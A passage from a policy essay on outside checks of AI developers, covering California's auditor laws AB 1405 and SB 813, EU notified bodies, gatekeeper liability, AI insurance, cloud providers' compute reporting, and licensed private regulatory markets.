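On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the supply of auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits examine the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can write malware would count only if it formed part of such an audit.

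Applicants list their certifications, the laws under which they conduct audits and the standards they apply, but they do not have to pass an examination. The state publishes this information with a warning that it does not endorse the auditors. Customers will be able to compare auditors more easily, but an incompetent firm could probably still register.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to design, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit. Individuals may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to please the company during the audit.

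Anyone can report misconduct through the registry's website, and an audit firm may not punish an employee who does so. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry, can investigate a firm and remove it from the registry. Removal would stop the firm from selling covered audits in California, so AB 1405 raises L.

The law does less to raise q, the chance that someone will catch a false report. The auditor gives its report to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state, so an employee of the audit firm may be the only person able to expose a bad audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

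The registry could also be expensive for small auditors. The agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 audit firms split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000. That might deter a non-profit with a dozen staff from registering, though a large accountancy firm could easily afford it.

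### What SB 813 lost before it passed

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency will designate them for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for the first designation.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO or be audited at all. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment terms cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is free of the company's control. It must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

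Many summaries of SB 813 describe earlier versions of the bill. GovBuddy's summary, which appears just above the final text, still mentions a state commission that legislators had removed.

| Version | Who would assess AI systems | Effect of an assessment in court |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Private certifiers designated by the attorney general | Certification is a defence against most injury claims |
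| **May 2025** | Private certifiers | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise |
| **July 2026** | Auditors applying a state commission's standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| **September 2026, final** | IVOs using methods they propose to the agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version of California's SB 813 grew out of a proposal for licensed private regulators, and its liability shield was the most controversial part. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff of the state's Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. They also noted that the certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

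Legislators first weakened developers' protection from liability. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, in which a certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law has no such presumption. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and the person sues, the company can tell the court about its audit, but the court can still find the company careless.

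Removing the shield weakened demand for IVOs, because developers would have greatly valued a certificate that could defeat a lawsuit. But removing it probably also helped keep IVOs honest. Companies will pay more for a lenient certificate when certificates are worth more, so the shield would have raised B while also attracting clients.

The next version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum for obeying the law and a stricter one for companies that wanted to do better. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand every industry that uses AI. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators gave the remaining work to the agency.

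Without a commission to write standards, each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but two IVOs could still apply very different tests to the same model. Every IVO must describe its methods in a yearly report to the agency and the legislature, but the report does not have to include what the IVO found at any company.

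The final SB 813 therefore mainly creates a supply of better auditors. Losing a designation would hurt an IVO only if clients valued it, and so far no client has to choose a designated IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told CIO Dive that she expected the two laws to be a first step towards more compulsory audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

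### Assessors in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives some outside assessors the power to keep a product off the market. Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which designates private assessors and notifies the European Commission. The assessors then become notified bodies (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). They must be independent of the company whose system they assess.

Most high-risk systems will never go to a notified body, because their providers check their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do the same if they follow harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, so the delay to those standards could give notified bodies more work. AI in medical devices and other regulated products generally goes through whatever outside checks those products already need.

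A notified body examines the provider's technical documents and quality management system. It can also inspect the training data and run its own tests. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the AI system in the EU. Refusal is a much stronger sanction than a critical report in Illinois, but it gives the provider more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

The Act makes shopping around harder. A provider has to declare that it has not sent the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse. These rules help after a refusal, but they do not stop a provider from applying first to a body with a reputation for leniency.

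For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the notified body's job. The provider cannot choose its assessor, so B largely disappears. National market surveillance authorities can also examine other systems after they go on sale, which raises the chance of exposing a careless certificate, and can fine companies for breaches. Not every country was ready for this work. Marcelin reports that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states.

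The Commission, rather than notified bodies, supervises frontier models themselves, using a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, or refuse, as Meta did, and show it another way.

The code's safety chapter requires developers to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days.

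Both exceptions give developers some discretion, as Local Law 144 gave employers. But a New York employer could decide that the law did not apply without telling anyone, while a signatory has to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office. The office can then ask questions or commission its own evaluation. This makes the unjustified use of an exception easier to challenge, but only if the office has staff who can tell whether two models are similar.

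The code's definition of an independent evaluator excludes anyone with a financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 uses very similar wording but leaves out "financial", and instead requires the agency to ensure that money does not affect an IVO's judgement. The European test is stricter as written, but an evaluator that depends on fees from a few developers could find it hard to meet.

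### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

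The board committee could be useful, because an auditor with bad news needs to reach someone more senior than the managers responsible. The accord also includes Meta and xAI, which have used outside assessors less consistently than some other companies. But a company's promise to have an auditor does not give the auditor a legal right of access or protect it from dismissal, so the accord leaves the auditor's incentives almost unchanged.

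The agreement might still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that publicly claimed to have had an audit when it hadn't would risk FTC action. A company that quietly hired an undemanding auditor would face much less risk.

### Combining a duty with a licence

Illinois will require audits but will not license the auditors. California will designate auditors as IVOs, and Illinois could accept that designation as proof of competence. This would give frontier developers a reason to hire IVOs, which California will not require them to do. An IVO that lost its designation in California could then lose its work in Illinois too.

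The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would put both parts in one federal law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. IVOs would have a right to see staff and unredacted documents. The centre would review their results, refer violations to the attorney general and revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules.

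This would raise both q and L, because a public body would read the results and could end an IVO's business. It could also reduce conflicts between state laws, which the trade association TechNet raised as an objection to SB 813. Illinois already allows developers to comply with its Act by following designated federal rules, if those rules include audits at least equivalent to its own.

The developer would still hire the IVO, so the draft leaves B mostly intact. If legislators won't let a regulator choose the auditor, they could at least make dismissals public. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must already announce when they change their financial auditor and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could still replace an auditor after a bad report, but regulators and customers would know to ask why.

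## Gatekeepers, insurers and suppliers made to police others

Gatekeepers are third parties that can stop misconduct by withholding a service or approval that a firm needs. An investment bank can refuse to sell a company's shares, and a cloud provider can switch off the computers on which a developer trains its models. This gives them more direct power over a company than auditors have in Illinois or California, where an unfavourable audit will not by itself stop an AI company from selling anything.

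A gatekeeper that refuses a client loses the client's fees. The law can give gatekeepers a financial reason to refuse anyway by making them pay for wrongs they could have stopped.

### When to make a gatekeeper liable

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, worked out when this makes sense. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
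2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could take its business.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a company wants to sell shares using false accounts. A fine may not deter its managers if the company will be bankrupt before anyone discovers the fraud, so the first condition holds.

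The second condition is harder to judge. An auditor with hundreds of clients should be unwilling to risk its reputation for one of them. But Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers* that this restraint can fail if one client pays a large share of the auditor's fees, or if investors cannot recognize a bad audit.

The third condition fails if the company can find a more obliging auditor or do without one. A law that requires every company to have audited accounts prevents it from doing without an auditor, but not from finding a more obliging one. The fourth condition fails if the auditor can find the fraud only by redoing the company's bookkeeping from the beginning.

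Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper can do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a missing licence. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can watch and influence its conduct, as a company's lawyer might. A whistleblower tells the authorities instead of blocking the client.

Whether a gatekeeper blocks wrongdoers or reports them affects how carefully it checks its clients. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, considers a government that catches fewer wrongdoers but punishes each one more severely. A gatekeeper that fails to block wrongdoers is then also less likely to be caught, so it has less reason to check carefully. A gatekeeper that reports wrongdoers could become more or less careful, because heavier punishment also makes each report a stronger deterrent.

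This caution can harm innocent people. Banks must check that customers are not laundering money, and a bank that fears a fine may find it cheaper to leave a whole region than to examine each customer. Huang cites banks that have left Caribbean countries, where people with risky profiles already struggled to get accounts. Neither the bank nor the regulator bears the harm to the people excluded.

### What liability does to fees

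Honest clients can also face higher fees. Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, and five of them will each cause a loss of 1,000 that it must cover. It expects to pay 5,000 but can't tell which five are dangerous, so it adds 50 to everyone's fee. A lawful client who was only 30 better off for using the gatekeeper at the old fee now leaves. The dishonest clients probably stay, because they expect to gain much more than 50 from their fraud.

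If 20 lawful clients leave, the remaining 80 have to cover the same 5,000, so the increase grows to 62.50 each and may drive out more of them. The gatekeeper can limit the increase by checking its clients. If a check costs 20 per client and identifies four of the five wrongdoers, the gatekeeper spends 2,000 on checks and pays 1,000 for the fraud it misses.

| | Clients who remain | Cost to share | Increase in each fee |
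|---|---|---|---|
| **No checks, nobody leaves** | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| **No checks, 20 lawful clients leave** | 80 | 5,000 | 62.50 |
| **Checks, four wrongdoers turned away** | 96 | 3,000 | About 31 |

The checks make the service cheaper for honest clients and prevent four of the losses. They would not be worthwhile if each check cost 60, or if they turned away many honest clients.

*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that liability encourages gatekeepers to monitor their clients but also raises fees, which may drive out only the law-abiding ones. Langenbucher summarises the paper's three possible results when gatekeepers can't tell lawful clients from wrongdoers. Lawful clients may leave while the number of wrongdoers stays the same, the whole market may collapse as fees keep rising, or nothing may change because the service is worth much more to every client than the fee increase.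 The case for liability therefore depends heavily on whether gatekeepers can tell the two apart at a tolerable cost.

Under strict liability, a gatekeeper such as an auditor pays for any misconduct it fails to catch, however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Strict liability saves courts from deciding how careful the auditor should have been, but it can expose the auditor to losses too large to insure.

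In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, the law professor Frank Partnoy proposed a compromise for securities fraud. Gatekeepers would have to contribute to any damages the company paid, even if they had been careful, but they could limit their share to a percentage agreed and disclosed in advance. Investors could then see how much of its own money an auditor was willing to risk on a client. Neither the United States nor Germany has made auditors strictly liable to investors, despite the frauds at Enron and at Wirecard, a German payments company.

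Another option is to make gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator early. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes one such proposal as promising, because gatekeepers would find it harder to protect themselves by not looking for wrongdoing.

### The breast implant case

A scandal over breast implants shows how uncertain a certifier's liability can be. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had assessed the manufacturer as a notified body, the same type of private assessor that the AI Act uses. A woman sued TÜV, arguing that surprise inspections or a check of the manufacturer's invoices would have exposed the fraud.

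According to Langenbucher, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test individual devices or read business records. The court left compensation to national courts. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, while French courts found the company negligent for the same work under the same directive, which made compensation possible for thousands of women.

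EU rules on medical devices now require certifiers to make unannounced visits. This duty is much clearer than the one the courts gave them, and a patient's protection depends less on where she sues.

### Three groups of AI-gatekeepers

Langenbucher calls outsiders that check whether companies developing or using AI comply with the law "AI-gatekeepers", and she divides them into three groups. The first is established auditors and law firms, which have reputations to protect but may also sell consulting to the companies they check. The second is specialist start-ups, which may understand AI better but have little reputation to lose, so it can be rational for them to win clients with lenient certificates. The third is gatekeepers with public accreditation, such as the EU's notified bodies.

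Most companies can choose whether to hire outside checkers, which takes away a gatekeeper's main power. Langenbucher expects investors and business customers to demand outside checks anyway. She is less confident about consumer products, because a company may find it cheaper to sell a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit.

She rejects strict liability for all three groups. Financial auditors work with concepts that have fairly settled meanings, but AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. An AI-gatekeeper could do careful work and find out years later that a court preferred a different test. It often has only enough access to examine one question, such as bias, but the public may read its certificate as approval of the whole product. A gatekeeper facing liability for everything that went wrong would probably protect itself by recommending too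 many precautions.

These are good arguments against strict liability, but they do not rule out liability for negligence. A court can find an auditor careless for certifying a test the auditor never ran, without having to define fairness.

Langenbucher would rely mainly on transparency and governance. Gatekeepers would publish their general testing methods and standards, and give each client a short certificate or score. The certificate would state what the gatekeeper tested without revealing how the client met the requirements. Developers could then prepare for the tests, and regulators and rival gatekeepers could improve them. She accepts that gatekeepers would lose some of the commercial value of their methods, and that publication might lock in standards too early.

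This arrangement would make a bad method easier to spot than an auditor's failure to follow a good one, so someone would still need to repeat a sample of the tests, as was done in Gujarat.

Her governance rules apply to both the gatekeeper and its client. The gatekeeper would need accreditation and independence, on the model of notified bodies. The client would need something like a board's audit committee, which would also have to help lawyers and engineers understand each other. Some boards have begun to assign this work. Citigroup gave oversight of AI to its technology committee, and Meta has a committee on privacy and product compliance.

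### How insurers regulate

Partnoy (2004) wanted gatekeepers to act more like insurers. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* describes a market in which they would take on part of the risk that a client's disclosures are false, rather than only lend the client their reputation. Insurers already accept other people's risks for a fee, and they have several ways of reducing those risks.

The simplest way for an insurer to influence a client's behaviour is through price. Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fire that would cost $10 million, and sprinklers would cut the chance to 0.4 per cent. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $40,000 a year, so the insurer can offer an annual discount of up to $60,000. The factory will install sprinklers if their annual cost is less than the discount.

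Insurers can also attach conditions. A policy may require a working alarm, or make the factory pay the first $100,000 of any loss so that it still has a reason to be careful. Some insurers inspect what they cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An insurer can also refuse cover, which may close a business if the law, a bank or a landlord requires insurance.

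In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes police others better than governments can. Insurers collect detailed information about accidents and lose money if they misjudge a risk, and competition pushes them to price it accurately. Ben-Shahar and Logue suggest relying more on insurance in fields such as food safety.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often reduce risk much less than this theory predicts. An insurer can make a profit on a dangerous client by charging enough. If it pays for research into safer equipment, its competitors can use the results, and a client it has helped become safer may move to a cheaper insurer the next year. Insurance can even increase risk, because a company that expects someone else to pay has less reason to be careful.

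Evidence from other kinds of insurance supports both sides. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' liability insurance and found that insurers did little to monitor or improve how companies were run. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) found that insurers had influenced the training and policies of American police departments. A few small towns closed their departments after losing their insurance.

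The difference probably comes largely from bargaining power. A small town can't afford a large verdict and has few insurers to choose from, while a large company can change insurers or pay many claims itself. Frontier developers are much more like the large company.

### The market for AI insurance

Many ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so companies could argue that the policies covered AI-related losses. Some insurers have been moving to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's especially broad wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

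An exclusion may make a company more careful, because it will have to pay for any harm itself. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the company's AI or suggest improvements, and an injured person may get nothing if the company can't pay.

Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began working with insurers at Lloyd's of London to offer a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a customer-service chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. The insurer can test the chatbot before agreeing a price, and can measure the fall in accuracy it is insuring against.

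The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance cover to its AIUC-1 standard, which sets requirements for AI agents on matters such as security and reliability. An outside auditor checks the agent against these requirements, and the result helps a company get insurance. Langenbucher expects that insurers might insist on outside gatekeepers to reduce their exposure.

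How much an insurer cares about honest certificates depends on who bears the loss. A firm that writes the standard and arranges the policy, but passes most of the claims to another insurer, may care more about signing up customers than about honest certificates.

Policing by insurers works best for frequent, moderate losses, which produce enough claims for insurers to learn from. A catastrophe that has never happened gives them almost no data. If the chance of an AI system causing a $100 billion loss is one in 1,000 a year, the fair annual premium is $100 million before expenses. If it is one in 10,000, the premium is $10 million. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so a discount for better safety would also be largely guesswork.

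Insurers also rely on their clients having accidents at different times. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. The insurer would need enough money to pay them all at once.

The largest developers have already had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. That year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case brought by authors.

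A developer also has little reason to insure against a loss larger than the company's value. If a company worth $50 billion causes $100 billion of damage, bankruptcy limits what its shareholders lose, and insurance for the rest would mainly benefit the victims. A law could require such cover, but insurers would probably want a limit on their liability and a public or industry fund for anything above it, like the shared cover for American nuclear accidents.

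### Companies that police their business partners

An insurer or auditor can lose a client that dislikes its conditions. A large buyer is in a stronger position because its suppliers depend on it for money. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how American agencies have used this advantage by requiring large companies, which he calls "enforcer-firms", to police the businesses they deal with. These companies must write contracts that let them inspect their partners, and must either pressure partners that break the rules or stop dealing with them.

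In 2012, a Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices every two years. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could then hire another auditor. It later emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from millions of users' accounts through an outside app.

In 2019 Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and a new FTC order. The order requires Facebook to cut off app developers that don't certify that they follow its rules or don't justify their need for users' data. An app that depends on Facebook's users can't easily replace them, so the threat of being cut off is serious. The FTC can therefore reach thousands of developers by supervising one company it already regulates.

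Van Loo thinks enforcer-firms are too new to judge with confidence. He worries that they exercise public power without the openness and consultation expected of an agency. But companies that sell directly to consumers may respond to public concern more readily than auditors do. Facebook's example also shows that a company may need strong pressure to restrain partners that make its own product more attractive.

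### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Laura Boudreau (2024) tested this kind of power in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Bangladesh then strengthened its law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories did not comply properly.

Boudreau worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of mostly North American clothing companies that bought from these factories. In an experiment covering 84 factories, the Alliance began enforcing the committee law at a randomly chosen group and left the rest for later, so Boudreau could compare the two groups.

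Enforcement made the committees more active and improved compliance with the law. It also slightly improved measures of safety, and Boudreau found no sign that it reduced wages, employment or productivity. Most of the improvement came from factories that were already well managed. The badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

This is stronger evidence than the supply-chain audits described earlier, because factories were chosen for enforcement at random. It suggests that a buyer can make a supplier follow a procedure, but that pressure alone may not help if the supplier's managers lack the skill to use the procedure. Those factories might also have needed training.

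The conditions were also favourable. The buyers acted together, so a factory that defied the Alliance risked losing several customers at once. They were enforcing a fairly clear national law and had their own strong reasons to avoid another Rana Plaza. A single company enforcing a vague rule it never wanted would probably achieve less.

### What cloud providers can see

AI developers also depend on suppliers. Many rent computing power from cloud providers, the companies that run large data centres and sell access to their chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues propose that these providers protect customers' models from theft, keep records that help regulators see who is training large models, verify some of what customers claim about their work, and restrict or cut off customers that break the rules.

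Providers already have some of the information they would need, because they bill customers for usage. They know who pays, which chips a customer uses, how many and for how long. They can use this to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data.

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Large training runs rarely reach full speed, but at 40 per cent the total would still be about 10²⁶, the threshold in the Illinois law. The provider can therefore tell that this customer may be training a frontier model, even if it doesn't know the exact number of operations.

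It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Patterns of power use and network traffic may help distinguish training a model from running one for users, but they do not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none saw the whole run. Regulators would need to combine the providers' records to notice this.

The data centres that AI developers use also serve hospitals and banks, and closer inspection would threaten the confidentiality that customers pay for. Heim and colleagues therefore favour methods that rely on information about how customers use computing power rather than on access to their code or data.

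### Duties that never took effect

American officials tried to turn some of these ideas into law. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud providers. The department's draft, published in January 2024, would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report any that trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

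California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed the following year, puts its safety duties on developers and has no equivalent requirement for cloud providers.

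Nobody tried the duties, so neither failure shows that they were unworkable. SB 1047 contained many other provisions, and in his veto message Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

### When the provider has a stake in AI

Cloud providers meet some of Kraakman's conditions well. They can stop a training run quickly and record chip use at little cost. His third condition, that gatekeepers will actually prevent misconduct, is more doubtful because the largest providers have a stake in the AI development they would police. Google and Amazon build their own AI models and have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft also builds models, and it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025.

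A provider that cut off a developer it partly owned would lose a customer and reduce the value of its stake in it. The provider might be much quicker to report a competitor. Even an honest provider could learn commercially useful information by inspecting a rival's work, such as the date the rival started training a new model.

Narrow duties would reduce these conflicts. A provider could report every customer that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power, using the same form for its partners and its rivals, and leave the regulator to decide whether anything was wrong. The provider could also keep the staff who prepare the reports apart from those who build or sell AI models. The regulator could order shutdowns itself in all but the most urgent cases, and check a sample of reports against electricity and chip records.

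These duties would still not cover developers that own their computers. Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, and Google is its own cloud provider. A regulator would have to require the same reports directly from these companies. Otherwise, developers would have one more reason to build private data centres.

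## Licensed private regulators that compete for clients

In a regulatory market, the government would decide what rules had to achieve and license private regulators to write and enforce them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Auditors and cloud providers, by contrast, usually enforce rules that somebody else wrote.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the idea in detail. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy regulation under their scheme. They argue that governments cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but voters cannot remove the people who run them. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the aims and private firms would decide how to meet them.

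### How the market would work

The scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as a ban on unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as private regulators. They must show that their methods achieve the outcomes.
3. Every company in the field must sign a contract with a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and can switch later.
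4. The private regulator writes rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. Its power to do so comes from the contract and from the government's authorisation.
5. The government checks the results each private regulator achieves. It can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. One bank regulator might write a handbook and send inspectors, while another might connect software to a bank's systems to sample transactions automatically. If both kept money laundering below the government's limit, the bank could pick the cheaper one. Hadfield and Clark hope the chance of profit will attract investors and engineers to such technology, which they doubt governments would develop.

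Private regulators would have much more power than auditors. An auditor in Illinois will judge a developer by the developer's own framework, but a private regulator would write the requirements itself and could fine a developer for ignoring them.

A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Suppose Canada licenses regulators that check only the training data of facial recognition software, while the United Arab Emirates requires them to test the finished product. A company that wants to sell in both countries could choose a regulator licensed in both, and the two governments would not have to agree on a single rule.

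The basic design has changed little since the first version came out in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) used the example of protecting commercial drones from attacks on their AI systems, and suggested that industry might start the scheme voluntarily. The 2026 version applies the idea to frontier models and has the government set a deadline for joining. It also presents regulatory markets as an addition to other kinds of regulation, and as unsuitable for some uses of AI.

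### Failures the government can count

Self-driving cars suit the scheme well because crashes are fairly easy to count. Suppose the government allows one injury crash per million miles. If one private regulator's clients drive 50 million miles a year, they should have no more than about 50 injury crashes. If they have 80, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, so the government can investigate the regulator and threaten to revoke its licence. The government does not have to decide in advance how anyone should test the cars.

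A small regulator is harder to judge. If its clients drive 2 million miles a year, the limit allows them two crashes. Even if their cars exactly meet the limit on average, they have about a one in seven chance of four or more crashes in a year. If the government revoked licences at four crashes, it would sometimes close a good new regulator, but if it waited for more evidence, it might leave a bad one in business for years.

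The government would also have to allow for differences between clients, since cars on busy city streets face more hazards than cars on quiet motorways. It would need crash records from the police or hospitals, because a private regulator and its clients would both benefit from underreporting crashes.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

Hadfield and Clark also apply their scheme to the risk that terrorists will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not get dangerous help from a model. The group would decide what counted as high confidence and raise its requirements as testing improved.

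The government could not judge private regulators by counting catastrophes, because careful and careless ones would usually both have clean records. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator together have a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack, and those of a careless one have a one in 100 chance. After ten years, the careful regulator would have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one about 90 per cent.

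The expert group would therefore have to judge the companies' methods, which requires much of the expertise the government hoped to find in the market. Judging methods also weakens the division of labour in which the government sets outcomes but not methods.

A government might instead set a target that is easier to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Officials can check this easily, but a model that passes could still answer a question that helps a terrorist.

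Stress tests would be more useful. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could try to break into drones to test the private regulators responsible for them. For biological risks, officials could give each red-teaming company several models with hidden weaknesses and record how many of the weaknesses it finds. This would measure the company's skill, but not how hard it works when examining a paying client.

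### A model of how to pay private regulators

A careful private regulator has higher costs than a careless one, so the government may have to pay it to be careful. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared two ways of doing this. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread as players copy more successful ones. Their results come from a model, not from observations of real regulators or companies.

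The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. The companies race in pairs to develop a new AI system. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. A high-quality regulator spends one unit on better tools and, in the main example, has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator spends nothing and catches no unsafe companies. A company that gets caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

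Companies see their regulator's quality before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others, called conditional, are safe only if their regulator is high-quality.

Under a bounty scheme, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' average profits are:

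| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Conditional** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a good regulator deters conditional companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its costs. It then stops investing in better tools, and the companies become unsafe again. In the long run, no regulators invested in better tools, and companies behaved as if the market did not exist.

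Vigilant incentives reward a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. When companies behave safely only under a high-quality regulator, such a regulator makes 0.2 units and a low-quality one makes nothing. Many regulators therefore invested in quality, and companies became safer. The improvement was incomplete because, when companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by not investing and hoping they stay safe.

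Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that regulated companies directly and was as good as the private regulators at catching unsafe behaviour. The government deterred more of this behaviour than the market did, but it also slowed companies down when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. The market did this less often because private regulators stopped investing when they could not deter companies.

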